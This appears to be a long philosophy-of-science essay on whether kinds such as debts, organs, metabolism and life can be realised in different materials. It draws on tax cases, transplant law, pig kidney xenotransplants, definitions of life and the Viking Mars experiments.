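The government had stressed that the money was in an account called "Reserve for Contingencies", which the bank listed with its capital rather than its liabilities. The judges replied that "no one knew exactly what it was" in accounting terms, and that a label could not turn a loan into an investment. Recording a transfer as a debt does not make it a loan either. The Tax Adviser's *Cleaning up intercompany debt* describes a transfer of $420,000 between two companies that both recorded it as a debt. They had not agreed on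 an interest rate or repayment date, and the recipient had given no written promise to pay. The Tax Court held that the transfer was not a genuine loan.

A different court might have decided against Mixon. By November 1960 the insurer had paid more than half of the claim, and the regulator agreed that the bank had plenty of cash, but he still refused to release any of the money. Bank examiners also thought that if the bank failed, the three directors would rank with its shareholders. On this evidence, a judge could reasonably conclude that repayment depended on the bank's fortunes, which is typical of equity. The Fifth Circuit thought the only real uncertainty was when the directors would be repaid. It also doubted, most persuasively I think, that a man with 15% of the shares would put up 80% of the risk capital and ask for no more shares in return.

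Judges disagreed about whether advances to Indmar, a successful maker of boat engines in Tennessee, were debt or equity. Its main owners, Richard and Donna Rowe, lent the company money at 10% interest. The notes had no maturity date, but the Rowes could demand repayment at any time. The Tax Court classed the advances as equity, but the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Indmar Products Co., Inc. v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2006).

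The Tax Court counted the missing maturity date against the Rowes. According to projectfinance.law's *Shareholder debt*, the appeals court thought it unimportant because these were demand loans. The Tax Court also took the 10% interest rate as a sign that the Rowes wanted a return on an investment. The appeals court replied that lenders want a return too, and that 10% was reasonable for an unsecured loan when a bank was charging Indmar 8% to 9.5% on a secured one.

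Other facts also fit both readings. Each year the Rowes agreed not to demand repayment for twelve months, which makes the advances look like permanent capital. But Richard Rowe demanded and received $650,000 in 1995 to buy a house. Judge Moore, dissenting in *Indmar*, thought the evidence significantly supported the Tax Court's decision.

Some of the thirteen factors are clearly evidential markers. Other banks' willingness to lend to the Bank of Graceville suggested that a sensible lender might have made a loan, but it did not make Mixon's advance one. An obligation to repay is a defining marker, because there is no debt without one. Judges who disagree about an advance must decide how the rules apply. They have no hidden cause to find, such as the virus that doctors could eventually test for when they disagreed about a case of polio. The Fifth Circuit treats whether an advance is debt as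 mainly a question of law, while the Sixth Circuit treats it as a question of fact.

### When prices fall

Debt is of scientific interest mainly because economists can say more about debts than how they are defined. In *The Debt-Deflation Theory of Great Depressions* (1933), the American economist Irving Fisher argued that heavy debts and falling prices together had caused the worst depressions.

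Suppose you owe 100 and prices fall by 20%. What used to cost 100 now costs 80, so the money you owe would buy as much as 125 did before:

100 ÷ 0.8 = 125

If you owe 100 and both prices and your wages fall by 20%, the debt becomes a quarter harder to repay. Even if you pay off 10, the remaining 90 is as hard to repay as 112.5 would have been before the fall. The real burden of debt grows whenever prices fall by a larger percentage than debts do.

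Fisher argued that debtors can cause this fall in prices by trying to repay, and summed up the result as "The more the debtors pay, the more they owe." When many people are too deep in debt, they sell goods and property in a hurry. As they pay off bank loans, bank deposits shrink, and the remaining money changes hands more slowly. Prices fall, so businesses lose profits and some go bankrupt. The others cut production and jobs. People become pessimistic and hoard cash, which slows spending further.

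By his estimate, Americans had reduced their debts by about 20% between 1929 and March 1933, while each dollar had come to buy about 75% more. The real debt had therefore risen by about 40%:

0.8 × 1.75 = 1.4

The arithmetic is true of any fixed sum of money, so on its own it might be one of Shapiro's "numbingly dull" laws. But the definition of debt doesn't imply that a rush to repay can put people out of work. Fisher called his conclusions tentative, and debt was not the only cause of the Depression. Still, his theory is a substantive claim about debts in general, and unlike Gresham's law, it doesn't depend on whether anyone can melt the money.

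The steps also don't depend on the medium in which debts are recorded. Fisher was writing about an economy of ledgers and paper bonds, but a homeowner whose mortgage is an entry in a database has the same reason to sell when their income falls. The medium can affect how quickly events unfold. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, which would have been difficult if they had needed to queue at a counter.

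The terms of the debt make a much greater difference. If a loan agreement ties the sum owed to the price level, a debt of 100 falls to 80 when prices fall by 20%, and its real burden stays the same. Shareholders have no fixed claim, so a company financed by shares is under less pressure to sell.

### The record and the obligation

If the importer and the bank agree to change "ninety days" to "nine hundred days", they alter a few marks on the page, but the importer now has a different obligation. When they convert the note into a database entry, they replace the whole physical record and the obligation stays the same.

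Under the *Conceptual Framework*, a company's obligation lasts until the company settles, transfers or replaces it. The importer could pay, negotiate a release, find someone else to take over the debt, or agree a new deal, such as giving the bank shares in the business. Declaring the debt cancelled would not end it. The UN Statistics Division calls this repudiation, and statisticians do not recognise it. If the importer hacked into the bank's server and deleted the entry, it would still owe £50,000.

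This suggests that the record of an ordinary loan is not the loan's realiser. If the paper burns, the lender may struggle to prove the debt, but the borrower still owes it. The statisticians' glossary describes bonds and similar securities as "evidence of a debt". Similarly, the philosopher Barry Smith argued that magnetic traces on computer disks only represent money. John Searle, who had described the traces as money, came to agree. If an ordinary loan has a physical realiser, it must be much wider than the record and include what the two parties said and did and how courts and officials would respond.

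Trade documents are a better example of different realisers. The UK Parliament limited the 2023 Act to documents that someone must possess to claim what is due, so control of the document is part of how the obligation works. Only one person can hold a paper original at a time. An electronic system has to secure exclusive control another way, such as by ensuring that a transfer deprives the previous holder of control. Paper and a database are therefore different realisers, because they secure exclusive control differently. A note on parchment would be the same realiser as one on paper, because it would secure control in the same way despite the different material.

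### Owing without knowing it

People can be mistaken about debts even though debts depend on rules that people made. Suppose a woman sells an inherited painting at a profit, unaware that she owes tax on the profit. The tax office doesn't know about the sale, so nobody believes she owes it anything. If an inspector finds the sale two years later, he discovers a debt that already existed, and may charge her interest for those two years.

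People can also believe in a debt that does not exist. The Tax Court held that Indmar owed $123,735 in extra tax because the Rowes' advances were equity. If the Sixth Circuit was right that the advances were loans, Indmar never owed tax on that ground, even though the tax authorities believed it did.

Accountants allow for such mistakes. If someone accuses a company of wrongdoing and demands compensation, it may be unclear what happened or how the law applies. The IFRS Foundation treats this as uncertainty about whether a liability exists, which a court ruling may resolve. If the facts are in dispute, the court is trying to find out something that is already true or false, but if the law is vague, it is less clear whether the judges discover the obligation or help create it.

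### Debts and acceptance

In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), Searle distinguished *brute facts*, such as the height of a mountain, from *institutional facts*, which exist only because people collectively accept certain rules. The rules typically have the form "X counts as Y in context C". Signing a promissory note, for example, counts as taking on a debt under English law. People accept the rules in Searle's sense if they go along with them, whether or not they like them.

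This is compatible with the teacher's mistake, because people accept general rules and need not have a belief about each case. Searle's own example is a banknote that falls through a crack in the floor of the printing works. It is money even if nobody ever sees it or thinks about it. But there would be no debts if everyone permanently stopped accepting that anybody could owe anything, whereas polio would still paralyse people if everyone stopped believing in viruses.

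People can also change the rules by voting, though no committee could decide by vote what causes polio. On 18 November 2026, according to the IFRS Foundation, all 13 members of its accounting board tentatively decided to go ahead with new requirements on how companies account for levies.

Debt may therefore seem a poor guide to other kinds. A critic could argue that its material doesn't matter because people have agreed that it doesn't. Stomachs digested food and bacteria were alive long before there were people to make rules about them. A toothache hurts even if everybody else denies it. If these things don't depend on people accepting them, we can't make their material irrelevant by agreeing to ignore it.

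The reply is that dependence on rules and independence of substrate are separate features. A kind can have either one without the other:

| | Only one material will do | Different materials will do |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on accepted rules | A note that transfers rights by possession, in English law before the 2023 Act | An ordinary loan |
| Does not depend on accepted rules | Water | Electrical resistance |

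Before the Act, the rules made the material of such a note matter. By contrast, copper and aluminium wires can have the same electrical resistance whatever rules people accept.

The reply refutes the claim that only kinds created by rules can have members made of different materials. It does not show that organs, life or experience are like resistance rather than water. Debt is an unusually clear case of a kind with defining markers because people can decide what the markers are. Lawyers can read the Act to find out whether an electronic note is valid, but the question of whether a stomach could be made of plastic can't be answered that way.

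## Organs as kinds fixed by function

Lawmakers have to decide which body parts the rules for organ transplants cover. The European Union's *Directive 2010/53/EU* (2010) defines an organ as a "differentiated part of the human body, formed by different tissues" that keeps its structure, its blood vessels and the capacity to carry out physiological functions fairly independently. A kidney qualifies because it can make urine in another body once surgeons connect its blood vessels, but a cornea does not qualify because it has no blood vessels.

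Under the Directive, part of an organ also counts as an organ if surgeons use it for the same purpose as the whole, so a piece of liver from a living donor qualifies. But a pig's kidney doesn't, however well it works, because it does not come from a human body.

US transplant rules list the main organs by name, such as the kidney, liver and heart. Hands and faces were harder to place. A hand consists largely of skin, bone, tendon and muscle. The Food and Drug Administration regulates grafts of tissues such as skin, bone and tendon, while a different agency oversees kidney and heart transplants, as the Federal Register (2013), the US government's official journal, explains. Yet a whole hand needs a blood supply, as a kidney does. According to the National Academies' *Advancing Face and Hand Transplantation* (2025), the transplant rules have counted such grafts as organs since July 2014. A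 graft must meet nine criteria, which appear in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 42. Public Health § 42.121.2 Definitions*:

| Criterion, in brief | What it does |
|---|---|
| 1. Surgeons must connect its blood vessels | Excludes corneas and ordinary grafts of bone or skin |
| 2. It contains several types of tissue | Excludes a single tendon |
| 3. It comes from a human donor as one structural unit | Excludes animal parts and cells from a laboratory |
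| 4. It goes into a human recipient as one unit | Excludes parts that someone has broken up for their tissue |
| 5. Processing has barely altered it | Excludes parts that engineers have turned into something new |
| 6. It does the same basic job in the recipient as in the donor | Excludes parts that surgeons put to a different use |
| 7. It is not combined with another article, such as a device | Excludes hybrids of flesh and machine |
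| 8. It deteriorates without blood, so nobody can freeze it for storage | Picks out grafts that need a recipient quickly |
| 9. The recipient's body may reject it | Picks out grafts whose recipients need drugs that raise the risk of infection |

Only the first and sixth criteria mention function. The eighth and ninth describe practical problems that hands share with kidneys. If surgeons learned to freeze hands for years, a frozen hand would fail the eighth criterion and no longer count as an organ, even if it gripped as well as before once thawed. The sixth criterion gives no test for whether two body parts do the same basic job. For example, a surgeon might replace a missing thumb with a donor's big toe. Both digits bend and bear weight, but the toe is for walking and the thumb is for gripping.

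The EU may soon count hands as organs too, using a shorter list of markers. A draft amendment in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would count as an organ any differentiated part of the human body that contains several types of tissue and whose blood vessels surgeons have to connect. The amendment does not mention freezing or rejection.

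### Two accounts of function

We can apply these rules only if we know what a part's function is. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Most people would call only the pumping its function, and philosophers explain why in two main ways.

On the *selected-effects* account, a part's function is whatever natural selection favoured it for doing. Larry Wright proposed an early version in 1973, on which the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping sound, because we have hearts as a result of our ancestors' hearts pumping blood.

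Christopher Boorse soon found a problem with this formula. He imagined a scientist who notices a leak in a hose carrying chlorine gas but is knocked out by the gas before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, yet nobody would call that its function. Ruth Millikan (1984) and Karen Neander (1991) avoided the problem by requiring a history of copying and selection. A heart's function is to pump because earlier hearts pumped, which helped their owners have offspring with hearts. The leak has no function on these accounts because it was not copied from earlier leaks.

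William Harvey worked out what the heart does in 1628, more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory of natural selection, which might seem to show that functions have nothing to do with selection. Millikan replied that her theory was about what functions are, not what people have in mind when they talk about them. Harvey could recognise the heart's function without knowing what made it a function, just as people could recognise water before they knew it was H2O.

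On the *causal-role* account, which Robert Cummins proposed in 1975, a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the whole that we want to explain. The heart's pumping helps to explain how the body delivers oxygen to its tissues, whatever the heart's history. Functionalists define pain in a similar way, by what it does now rather than by how creatures came to have it.

Cummins's account counts many effects as functions. The heart's thumping has a function too, if we want to explain how a doctor can detect a faulty valve with a stethoscope. Cummins accepted that functions are relative to the capacity under study. He thought this sort of analysis was worth doing mainly when the parts do much simpler things than the whole, so that their organisation explains a lot. The heart's contribution to noise hardly meets that standard.

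### Four ways to clean blood

A kidney can be so diseased that it filters nothing. On the selected-effects account, its function is still to filter blood, which is why we can say that it has failed. On Cummins's account, a part must be able to perform its function, so filtering is no longer this kidney's function, though it may still have others. Anderson and Locke (2025), in *Pre-clinical xenotransplantation*, point out that a transplant patient's own failed kidneys may stay in place and go on making renin, which helps to control blood pressure.

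A dialysis machine passes blood along one side of a membrane, and fluid on the other side carries away the waste. The machine has a causal role, at least if we treat it and the patient as one system. Wright's account of function applies to it, since the machine is at the bedside because it cleans blood, and Millikan's also allows functions that come from a designer's intentions. Neander's account covers only living things, so it does not apply to the machine.

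A pig kidney inherited its function from generations of pigs and the ancestors they share with humans. If it filters a patient's blood after a transplant, it also has a causal role in the patient's body.

An accident of development could leave someone with a lump of tissue that cleans their blood. The lump would have a causal role immediately, but no selected function, because no earlier lump had helped anyone survive. If the person's descendants inherited the lump and had more children as a result, later lumps would have the selected function of cleaning blood, even though they did exactly what the first one did.

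| Case | Is cleaning blood its selected function? | Is cleaning blood its causal role? |
|---|---|---|
| Failed kidney | Yes, but it cannot do it | No |
| Dialysis machine | Yes, if design counts as well as natural selection | Yes, during treatment |
| Pig kidney in a patient | Yes | Yes, while it works |
| Chance lump | No | Yes |

Many people find the selected-effects verdict on the lump hard to believe, but Millikan accepted verdicts of this sort. She wrote in 1984 that if molecules came together by accident to form your exact double, it would have no heart or liver, strictly speaking, and no beliefs, though it might well be conscious. On her account, the right material and behaviour do not make something a heart unless it also has the right history.

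Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in 1993 that biologists need both accounts, because selected effects explain why a part exists and causal roles explain how a system works. A doctor diagnosing the failed kidney needs some idea of what it is supposed to do, but can explain what is keeping the lump's owner alive by knowing only what the lump does.

### What a dialysis machine leaves out

*Physiological basis for xenotransplantation from genetically modified pigs to humans* lists three main functions of the mammalian kidney: it removes nitrogen-containing waste, regulates fluid and salts, and makes hormones. One of these hormones, erythropoietin, prompts the bone marrow to produce red blood cells.

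A dialysis machine removes waste and corrects fluid and salts during each session, but it makes no hormones. Patients who relied on the machine alone would tend to become anaemic, so many also receive the hormone erythropoietin as a drug. The machine and the drug together do work that one organ, the kidney, does in a healthy person.

Even in filtration, a dialysis machine only partly matches a kidney. Tim Andrews, an American with kidney failure, spent three days a week on dialysis for up to six hours at a time, according to Medical Brief. That is at most 18 hours, or about 11% of the week, whereas healthy kidneys work all the time. A researcher who tested patients' blood only at the end of a session would therefore overestimate how closely dialysis matches a kidney. Only around 40% of dialysis patients survive for five years, though many are old or have other serious illnesses, so we can't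 attribute all these deaths to dialysis.

A dialysis machine and a kidney count as different realisers of blood-cleaning because they clean blood in different ways. A kidney forces fluid out of the blood under pressure and then takes back about 99% of the water. Some generalisations apply to both, such as that waste builds up when either stops working. But the generalisation that a patient whose blood is clean will also make enough red cells applies only to the kidney.

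### Pig kidneys in human patients

Pig kidneys match human ones in more respects. eGenesis, an American biotechnology company, edits the pigs' genes to remove three sugars that would provoke immediate rejection, add seven human genes and disable viruses in the pigs' DNA. In 2024, surgeons in Boston put a pig kidney into a living person for the first time. The patient died 52 days later of heart problems unrelated to the transplant.

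Andrews, the second Boston patient, lived without dialysis for 271 days, according to Mass General Brigham's *How a pig-kidney xenotransplant served as a successful bridge to human transplant*. After about six months he had an infection, and his doctors reduced his immunosuppressive drugs. Damage to the kidney's small blood vessels followed and the kidney failed, but he received a human one in January 2026. The third patient's body also rejected the organ. The fourth, Molly Falco, still tires easily, but she reached a full year on 23 November 2026, the longest anyone has lived with an animal's organ, according to KSL's *'I was willing to try anything'*.

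A few patients are enough to show that a pig kidney can replace dialysis for months, but too few to establish how often it will. eGenesis expects to start a 33-patient trial in early 2027. In another trial, NYU Langone Health and its partners are testing a pig kidney with ten gene edits.

Researchers have compared the organ's other functions in monkeys and in brain-dead people. Anderson and Locke report that the pig kidney filtered more than 200 millilitres a minute in one brain-dead recipient, compared with a typical 100 or so in a healthy adult. Pig kidneys are worse than human kidneys at concentrating urine, so recipients may need extra fluid to replace the water they lose.

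The hormones are also an imperfect match. Renin cuts a protein in the blood, and pig renin seems to cut the primate version poorly. Firl, Lassiter and colleagues gave pig kidneys to seventeen macaques and found that the kidneys contributed little to the renin–angiotensin system (*Clinical and molecular correlation defines activity of physiological pathways*, 2023). Anderson and Locke nevertheless expect pig renin to be adequate in patients, because blood pressure and salt levels have mostly stayed stable. Pig erythropoietin is 82% similar to the human version, and *Kidney Xenotransplantation* describes its effectiveness in humans as uncertain.

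A transplanted pig kidney may be unchanged and release as much renin as it did in the pig, but have much less effect because the proteins around it are different. On the causal-role account, a part's function also depends on the rest of the system, so we can't always identify its function by examining the part alone.

### Same ancestor or same job

Another reason to call the failed kidney a kidney is that it has the same origin as healthy ones. In 1843, the anatomist Richard Owen defined a *homologue* as "the same organ in different animals under every variety of form and function". An *analogue* is a part that has the same function as a part of another animal. Since Darwin, biologists have explained homology by common descent. A bat's wing is homologous to a human arm but only analogous to a fly's wing. Confusingly, the US transplant rules call their sixth criterion "homologous use", although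 it is about whether the function is the same.

Classifying excretory organs by homology groups them differently than classifying them by function. Fish have kidneys homologous to ours, but most fish excrete most of their nitrogen waste through their gills. Insects use Malpighian tubules, thin tubes attached to the gut that evolved separately from our kidneys.

Biologists use both groupings because they support different generalisations. Animals produce ammonia when they break down protein. Ammonia is poisonous and takes a lot of water to flush out, so animals that live on land usually convert it into something safer. Birds and insects both make uric acid, which they can excrete with very little water. This similarity comes from the problem they both have to solve, not from a shared excretory organ.

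Other generalisations about organs depend on common descent. Damage to the gene PKD1 causes cysts in human kidneys, and disabling the mouse version of the gene can cause similar cysts in mice. Researchers have much less reason to expect this disease in an insect's tubules, and none to expect it in a dialysis machine. In this respect, homologous organs are historical kinds of the sort Millikan described.

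Neander argued that categories such as "heart" must be functional, because only a shared function could unite healthy hearts with diseased and malformed ones. Ron Amundson and George Lauder replied in 1994 that anatomists already unite them by homology, and can identify a structure before they know what it does. This reply works well for anatomy, where a fish's kidney is a kidney even though the gills remove most of the nitrogen waste. "Kidney" therefore partly names a line of descent, and "thing that cleans blood" is a better example of a kind defined by function alone.

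### The same function for what purpose?

Whether two things have the same function depends on why we are classifying them. A dialysis machine can do the same job as a kidney if the aim is to keep someone alive until a donor appears, but we have to treat the two as different if we want to know why that patient is anaemic.

US law uses different definitions of "organ" for different purposes. The definition reproduced by CustomsMobile, which applies to the ban on buying and selling human organs, includes the cornea, eye, bone and skin. Corneas don't need the network that gets kidneys to recipients quickly, but people might still want to sell them. Andrews's pig kidney did not count as an organ under either definition, since both cover only human parts. His doctors used it under an application for an investigational new drug.

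Doctors must choose a standard before they can judge whether a replacement kidney does the same job as the original, but whether it meets that standard isn't a matter of opinion. If they decide that it must keep blood pressure stable, they still have to find out whether pig renin can do that. For kidneys, the patient's survival and health provide an obvious standard. It is much less obvious what standard to use for a claim that a machine does "the same thing" as a conscious brain.

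A plastic stomach might be good enough for a patient if it stored food, mixed it with acid and released it slowly. But a living stomach also makes intrinsic factor, a protein the gut needs to absorb enough vitamin B12. Unless the plastic stomach made it too, the patient would probably need regular B12 injections, as people who have lost their stomachs do now. The plastic stomach would be of no use to a zoologist tracing how stomachs evolved.

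## Metabolism and life without an agreed definition

A technician has to replace the worn parts of a dialysis machine, but the cells of a kidney repair themselves using oxygen and nutrients from the blood. *Metabolism* is the chemistry that makes this repair possible. Cells break down some substances to release energy, and use energy to build others. They usually carry the energy between these processes in a small molecule, ATP. An adult makes and uses roughly their own weight in ATP every day, although the body contains at most a few hundred grams at any moment.

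Living things get their energy in different ways. Grass uses sunlight, people eat, and some bacteria live off dissolved iron. But some generalisations about metabolism cover many species. In 1932, the biologist Max Kleiber found that the energy B a mammal uses at rest rises with its mass M roughly as follows:

B ∝ M^(3/4)

A four-tonne elephant weighs as much as 100,000 mice of 40 grams each, but uses only about 5,600 times as much energy as one mouse. This estimate assumes that energy use rises with body mass to the power of 3/4. Biologists dispute the exact power, and bacteria seem to follow a different rule.

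### Three senses of metabolism

In the 1990s, some artificial life researchers hoped to create living things inside computers. Tom Ray, a tropical botanist, wrote Tierra, a program in which strings of code, which he called creatures, copied themselves and competed for memory. Some strings lost their copying instructions and evolved to use their neighbours' instead.

The philosopher Margaret Boden (1998), in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, denied that such creatures could be alive, because they have no metabolism as biologists understand it. She distinguished three senses of the word:

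- *Energy dependence*: the thing needs energy to exist and to go on existing.
- *An energy supply*: it has or collects a limited amount of energy, spends it on its activities, and stops when the energy runs out.
- *Self-maintenance*: it uses matter and energy to build and maintain its own body, as well as to power what it does.

Boden's examples were mostly programs and robots, but a candle flame is a good test too.

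| | Energy dependence | Energy supply | Self-maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candle flame | Yes | Doubtful, since it has fuel but does nothing except burn | No |
| Creature in a computer program | Yes | Only a simulated one | Only simulated |
| Robot that recharges its own battery | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Energy dependence is a very weak condition. Ray's creatures meet it, because unplugging the computer destroys them. An active volcano seems to meet it too, although Boden denies that volcanoes metabolise.

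Robots could meet the energy-supply condition by about 1950, when Grey Walter built two mechanical "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie, that moved around the floor and stopped to recharge their batteries. But the tortoises did nothing to make or repair their motors. Boden points out that biologists can't take an organism's body for granted, because how it comes to exist and survive is one of the main things they want to explain.

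The flame is harder to exclude because, as the biologist John Maynard Smith noted, it keeps its form while its molecules constantly change, as an animal does. Its heat also melts the wax that feeds it. But organisms make their own parts and store energy through many chemical processes that depend on one another, whereas a flame doesn't make its wax or wick and can't save energy for later.

Simulating these processes is not enough for Boden. In the computer game *Creatures*, animals called norns have a virtual body chemistry with 255 substances. A norn can starve or poison itself, but it contains no actual glucose. Even if a program represented every reaction in a bacterium, the computer running it would still depend on a factory for new parts.

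However, Boden accepts that a self-maintaining body need not, in principle, be carbon-based, though carbon may be the only element that forms enough stable and complex molecules. On her account, metabolism could therefore have several realisers, but a computer simulation would not be one of them.

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela had proposed a similar concept, *autopoiesis*, or self-production. An autopoietic system continuously makes its own components and its own boundary, as a cell makes its membrane. They held that any interruption of this process is death. Boden, however, would not call a frozen spore dead even if it turned out to have no chemical activity, as long as its metabolism could restart.

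A supporter of artificial life could accept everything Boden says about metabolism and still ask why life requires it. She replies that advances in biology have confirmed its importance, and that we would drop the requirement only if we already assumed that life is an abstract pattern. But biologists have studied metabolism only in organisms on Earth, so their findings don't show that all possible life must have it.

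### NASA's definition

NASA's working definition of life is "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". According to *The Origin, Extension, and Future of the “NASA Definition” of Life* (Cowing, 2026), it came from one of the agency's working groups, and the biochemist Gerald Joyce introduced it in four sentences of a book's foreword. The word "chemical" excludes Ray's strings of code, even though they evolve.

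Mules are a well-known problem for this definition. They are obviously alive but almost always sterile, so they can't pass on variation to offspring. A single fertile rabbit does not evolve either, because only populations do. We could say that an animal is alive if it belongs to a species that reproduces and has evolved. Boden objects that whether something is alive would then depend on facts outside it, and the status of mules would still be in doubt.

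Flu viruses evolve so quickly that manufacturers must regularly update the vaccine, but a virus has no metabolism of its own and can multiply only inside a host's cells. Whether it is alive under NASA's definition depends on what "self-sustaining" means. Tapeworms are not alive if the term means surviving without other organisms, but viruses may qualify if it allows for dependence on a host. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life* concludes that the definition might include viruses while excluding mules.

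The definition is also hard to use, because a lander on Mars can't wait thousands of years to see whether something evolves. One suggested revision would have NASA *recognise* life in a self-sustained chemical system that demonstrates evolution by natural selection. This would make evolution evidence of life rather than a requirement for it, so a mule could be alive without passing the test.

*Temporal Retention of Information as a Biosignature* (2026) recounts that Edward Trifonov collected 123 definitions of life and analysed their wording. He reduced them to "self-reproduction with variations", which Ray's creatures would easily satisfy.

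### Only one example

Cleland and Chyba (2002) argue in *Defining ‘Life’* that this disagreement is unavoidable for now. Before molecular theory, people could not have settled what water is by arguing about whether it must be tasteless or thirst-quenching. Alchemists called nitric acid *aqua fortis*, or "strong water", which was reasonable going by appearances. Only a theory of molecules could show that it was a different substance. Cleland and Chyba think biologists are in a similar position, because they have many observations of living things but no general theory of what makes things alive. They accept that there may never be such a theory, since life might not be a natural kind. Its definition would then be a matter of linguistic choice.

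Biologists have a further difficulty that chemists did not have with water. All known organisms descend from a single common ancestor, so a feature they all share may be inherited rather than essential to life. They share DNA, ATP and an almost identical genetic code, and they build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, although most amino acids also have a mirror-image form. Perhaps any living thing needs a molecule that does what DNA does, but the use of left-handed amino acids could easily be an accident that every later organism inherited.

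Studying more species does not solve this problem, because the millions of species on Earth share a common ancestor. They therefore count as one example of how life can begin and what it can be made of. Similarly, if scribes copied a spelling mistake from one original into a hundred medieval manuscripts, the copies are not a hundred independent pieces of evidence for that spelling.

In Primordial Scoop's *The Problem with Agnostic Biosignatures*, Cleland therefore recommends using a varied list of tentative criteria to look for anomalies that might be biological. By contrast, Boden (2003), in *Alien life*, holds that we could recognise alien life only if we were clear about life's defining criteria. Cleland has the better argument, because although engineers designing a lander need to know what it should measure, they can treat each measurement as evidence without deciding what is essential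 to life.

### Impossible or pointless?

The philosopher Edouard Machery argues in *Why I Stopped Worrying About the Definition of Life* that defining life is impossible if we mean the everyday concept and pointless if we mean a scientific one.

Machery thinks the everyday concept of life has no definition. Psychologists have found that people classify typical members of a category faster and more reliably than unusual ones. This would be surprising if people checked a list of necessary conditions, but not if they judged similarity to familiar examples. A definition that fits most people's judgements would have to ignore the awkward cases, and different choices about which to ignore would give different definitions.

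Scientists could define their own concept of life, but Machery expects different disciplines to define different ones. A chemist trying to make life in a laboratory can watch for evolution, but a scientist with a probe on Mars can't. Researchers in artificial life ignore the molecules that other scientists use as clues. Machery sees no neutral way to choose between the resulting definitions. Requiring things to meet all of them, or at least one, would only add another definition.

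"Pointless" is too strong. US law defines "organ" differently for transplants and for the ban on sales, and each definition is useful for its purpose. Machery is sympathetic to using a separate definition in each field, but replies that this concedes his main point, that no single definition tells us what life is. His argument also relies on the prediction that the disciplines will not converge. Cooks and climate scientists have different interests in water, yet both accept that it is H₂O. If life has an underlying nature like that, biologists and astronomers might eventually agree about it too.

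For *What Lives?* (2025), Bender, Kofman and colleagues asked scientists and philosophers to define life in about three sentences and collected 68 answers. The biologist František Baluška answered "Living Cells and All Their Constructs". The physicist Christoph Adami called life "information that can replicate itself". Bender and colleagues then used three language models to rate how far each pair of definitions agreed, from −1 (incompatible) to 1 (fully aligned). They averaged 18 ratings for each pair and used the averages to sort the definitions into eight groups.

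Two overlapping groups contained 45 of the 68 definitions. One emphasised systems that maintain themselves and pursue goals, and the other emphasised systems that organise themselves by using up energy. Both drew on several disciplines, which is mild evidence against Machery's prediction. But people whose definitions sound alike may still disagree about whether viruses are alive. The groups were also not very stable, since the three models found between seven and eleven of them and treated only about 54% of pairs of definitions the same way. Bender and colleagues picked the experts by hand and did not claim they were representative.

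In 54% of the definitions, life was a matter of degree. Schilling and Krauss (2026), in *Can artificial systems become conscious?*, take the lack of sharp divisions between definitions to suggest that life itself may be a continuum. They conclude that anyone who thinks consciousness requires life must specify which features of life matter. That demand is fair, but the inference from definitions to life itself is weak, because opinions about a fossil's age may vary continuously even though the fossil has only one age.

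Many of the same experts again failed to agree in a later email discussion, which Kofman, Adami and colleagues (2026) published as *Defining Life*. Scientists have been looking for life on other planets for half a century without an agreed definition.

### The Viking experiments

NASA's two Viking landers reached Mars in 1976 and tested its soil for microbes. In the *labelled-release* experiment, the lander added a few drops of nutrients containing radioactive carbon to a soil sample. Microbes that consumed the nutrients should have given off radioactive gas. Gas appeared quickly at both landing sites. When a lander heated the soil to 160°C for three hours beforehand, which should have killed any microbes, almost no gas appeared.

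Harold Klein, who led the biology team, wrote that without the other experiments, scientists would almost certainly have taken these results as evidence of life. But another instrument heated soil to as much as 500°C, analysed the vapour and found no organic molecules that the scientists attributed to Mars. It is hard to see how microbes could exist without organic molecules. Growing microbes would also be expected to release another burst of gas after a second dose of nutrients, but there was none. This suggested that a reactive chemical in the soil had broken down the first dose and then run out.

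The evidence that there were no organic molecules has since become much weaker. Cleland and Chyba report that the instrument could have missed about a million bacteria per gram of soil. In 2008, the Phoenix lander found perchlorate, a salt that destroys organic molecules when heated. The Curiosity rover later found organic molecules in Martian rocks.

Perchlorate also supports a chemical explanation of the gas. In 2013, Richard Quinn and colleagues showed that radiation can turn perchlorate into compounds that break down such nutrients. Most scientists now favour a non-biological explanation, though Gilbert Levin, who designed the labelled-release experiment, maintained for the rest of his life that it had detected microbes.

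### How often does it happen without life?

Heating the soil was a sensible control, but it could not distinguish microbes from chemicals that heat also destroys. A marker's value as evidence of life depends on how often it occurs both with and without life.

Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 sites on a planet have had life, and that a certain mineral occurs at 90 of them. (These numbers are invented.) If non-living processes produce the mineral at 1% of the other 9,900 sites, it occurs at 99 of those. A site with the mineral then has a 48% chance of having had life:

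90 ÷ (90 + 99) ≈ 0.48

If non-living processes produce it at 30% of the other sites, the chance falls to about 3%:

90 ÷ (90 + 2,970) ≈ 0.03

The marker is equally common where there has been life in both cases, but the rate of false positives differs. This rate is often the hardest to estimate, because scientists may not know all the non-living processes that matter. In 1976, for example, nobody knew that there was perchlorate on Mars.

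### The assembly index

In 2021, the chemists Stuart Marshall and Leroy Cronin and their colleagues proposed a marker that non-living processes should almost never produce. A molecule's *assembly index* is the smallest number of steps needed to build it by joining parts, when anything already made can be reused. For example, the word TARTAR takes three steps to build from single letters: joining T and A, adding R, and joining TAR to a copy of itself. PLANET, also six letters long, takes five steps because nothing in it repeats. For molecules, the basic parts are chemical bonds.

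Random reactions might occasionally produce a molecule with a high index, but they are unlikely to produce many identical copies of it, as cells do all the time. Marshall and colleagues estimated the index by breaking molecules apart in a mass spectrometer and counting the different fragments. They tested about a hundred molecules, as well as samples that included bacteria, yeast, minerals and a meteorite. Only material from living things scored above about 15, so they proposed this as a threshold. Some material from living things scored lower, so a low score is not evidence that life is absent.

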